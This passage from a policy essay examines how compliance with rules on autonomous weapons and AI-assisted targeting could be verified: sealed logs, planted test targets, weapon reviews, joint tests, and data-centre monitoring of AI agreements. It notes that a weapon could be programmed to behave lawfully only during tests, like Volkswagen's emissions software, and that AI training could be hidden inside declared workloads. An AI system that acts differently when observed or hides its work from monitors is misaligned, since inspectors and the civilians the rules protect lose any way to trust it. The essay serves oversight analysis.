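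It is harder to check that records are authentic. A hash shows that nobody has changed a record since the glass box sealed it, but not that the record was genuine to begin with. Random checks also reveal more than Gubrud and Altmann's proposal does. Sixty open records could show an enemy how well the army's sensors work, and perhaps who its informants are. Coe and Vaynman suggest giving access to a third party that reports only whether a state has complied. Both sides would have to trust the third party, but the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection body in Iraq to gather its own intelligence.

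### An approval is not a judgement

Even a genuine record may show very little. If B., the Israeli officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, had worked at a console with a glass box, the record would show an authorised person approving a target. This would satisfy a rule that requires only human approval.

A stricter rule could require 15 minutes per name and access to the underlying evidence. The log would then show that B. broke the rule by spending only 20 seconds. But officers in a hurry could open the phone records, leave them on the screen and do something else. Patterns in the log would still be informative. An officer who has approved 500 names without refusing any may have received an excellent list, but more likely isn't checking it.

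An army could test its reviewers by adding false targets to the list, much as airport security managers add images of weapons to X-ray screens. If it planted 20 cases in which the evidence pointed to a farmer or a school, and the reviewers approved 18 of them, their approvals would mean little, whatever the logs showed. This test comes closer than any record to measuring whether a person would have refused a wrong target. The army would need safeguards to keep anyone from attacking a planted target. Outsiders could not easily run the test because they would need access to the list, so it is more useful to a government checking its own officers than to one checking an enemy's.

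### Reviews, tests and declarations

Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, each state would review the legality of its own weapons, repeat the review after significant modifications, test the weapons, and investigate incidents that may have violated IHL. States may exchange their review practices, "bearing in mind national security considerations". The draft does not provide for international inspections or shared records of strikes. Negotiators could still add stronger checks, but only by consensus.

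A legal review can show what a government believes a weapon does and what limits it has set. Boulanin points out in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* that assessing autonomous systems takes a lot of money and expertise, which gives states a reason to share information. Sharing would help a small country that has bought a weapon it cannot test properly. But a review covers the weapon as designed and provides little evidence of how troops later use it.

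Declarations have a similar weakness. A government could list its autonomous weapons, their target profiles and the limits on their use, but nobody could be sure that the list was complete. If investigators later recovered an undeclared type, they would have clear evidence of a violation.

Joint tests would let other states see how a weapon behaves, such as whether it waits for an operator when it detects a person. The tests would not show that the army uses the same software in war. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. A weapon could also be programmed to comply only during tests, and an army would have more to gain from this than a carmaker.

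Investigating incidents could reveal more, because investigators can question the officers involved. But the draft relies on each state's "internal mechanisms", and outsiders may learn little from these. The Pentagon, for example, has not published its findings on Minab. In August 2026, the ICRC asked states to keep a requirement that the weapons' operation be traceable and explainable. This would help investigators reconstruct what happened, but only if they had access to the data.

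The enemy can also look for signs of autonomy. A pilot usually needs a radio link, so if a drone turns towards a soldier while jamming blocks all radio signals, it is probably guiding itself. But the pilot may have chosen that soldier before losing the link, or may be controlling the drone through an optical fibre, which emits no radio signal. A working link shows only that someone could have intervened. The operator of the supervised munition, for example, had a perfect video feed but could have let the countdown run out without looking at it.

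### Methods for checking AI agreements

In 2025 and 2026, researchers did a lot of work on verifying international agreements about AI, most of it on data centres. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of workshop proceedings from 2023, explains the emphasis on hardware by noting that software spreads easily and evades monitoring.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower protection, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been properly tested. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are hopeful that physical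 inspections of data centres could often replace the missing technology.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current that a chip draws to check declared workloads, including cases where someone has hidden AI training inside other declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster of chips, but does not address which uses a treaty should allow.

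These methods suit a treaty on training very large models. Baker and colleagues limit their study to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and acknowledge that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military purposes. A power meter at a data centre would not detect the brigade's ranking program, which might run on a single server, or the software in its munition, which has to run on hardware small enough to fit inside.

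Secure hardware could still help. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), it can let an outsider confirm that a particular model produced a particular output, so an investigator could establish which version of the ranking program had put the man fourth. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that current secure AI chips cannot yet do this for work spread across several chips, but this limitation would matter less for a small program. The technique would not show what the commander did with the ranking.

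The human sources on Baker and colleagues' list may be more useful than the devices. Baker and colleagues warn that whistleblower programmes work less well when only a few people need to know about a violation, but a headquarters that approves 1,000 targets a day needs many people, and each of them knows how long the reviews take. Abraham's sources on Lavender spoke out without any treaty to protect them.

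### The easiest rule to check

Gubrud and Altmann think a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be straightforward to verify, because most such vehicles have no room for a crew. But the ban would forbid a drone whose pilot watches a man for an hour and decides to spare him, while allowing a crewed aircraft to bomb everyone on a list that nobody had read. Armies would also have to give up a great deal. Coe and Vaynman give a similar example from between the world wars, when governments could have made limits on tanks easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones.

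Among the rules that governments are more likely to consider, limits on area and duration are probably the easiest to check. An inspector can measure a munition's fuel tank, and a munition with fuel for ten minutes cannot search for two hours. But these limits are the least connected to dignity, because a machine still selects whom to kill.

A ban on machines striking people, the rule that the contempt argument best supports, would be harder to check, but sealed records or intelligence about large trials could expose some violations. An enemy might also recover an unexploded munition and examine its software, but that evidence could be ambiguous, because a munition designed to attack tanks may carry software that recognises people so that it can avoid them.

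The duty to judge each strike, which follows from Heyns's and Asaro's arguments, is harder still to check, because outsiders can verify that someone approved a strike but not whether that person judged it for themselves. A ban on machine-generated lists may be the hardest to check, because an analyst can copy a name from a program's output into a file and write that a patrol reported it.

### Rules without inspectors

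Uppsala University (2026) finds that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight, and warns that these agreements "offer nothing to slow the collapse" as trust between governments declines. Gubrud and Altmann are more optimistic, and point to unverified rules that states regularly respect, such as the ban on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect.

A rule can affect an army even if no foreigner checks compliance. Instructors teach it to new officers, who then know they may refuse to approve a name they have had no time to examine. Procurement staff can require a targeting program to display the underlying evidence and log who opened it. If a commander sets a quota of approvals, a prosecutor can cite the rule in court and call the commander's subordinates as witnesses. Allies can refuse to share intelligence with an army that ignores the rule, or to sell it weapons.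 All this depends on a government that wants to obey the rule, or at least on courts and allies that can pressure it.

How much verification a rule needs also depends on what an army loses if its enemy cheats. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal can survive without inspections when there is little to gain from cheating. Reviewing targets that staff prepare in advance takes some staff and time, but it keeps the army from wasting bombs on civilians. The army would lose little by continuing these reviews even if the enemy approved its own lists without checking them. It would lose much more by recalling every drone that loses its link while the enemy's drones kept flying and chose their own targets. A government could therefore adopt the duty to review prepared targets on its own, but would probably want some evidence of the enemy's compliance before giving up drones that can attack people without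 a link.
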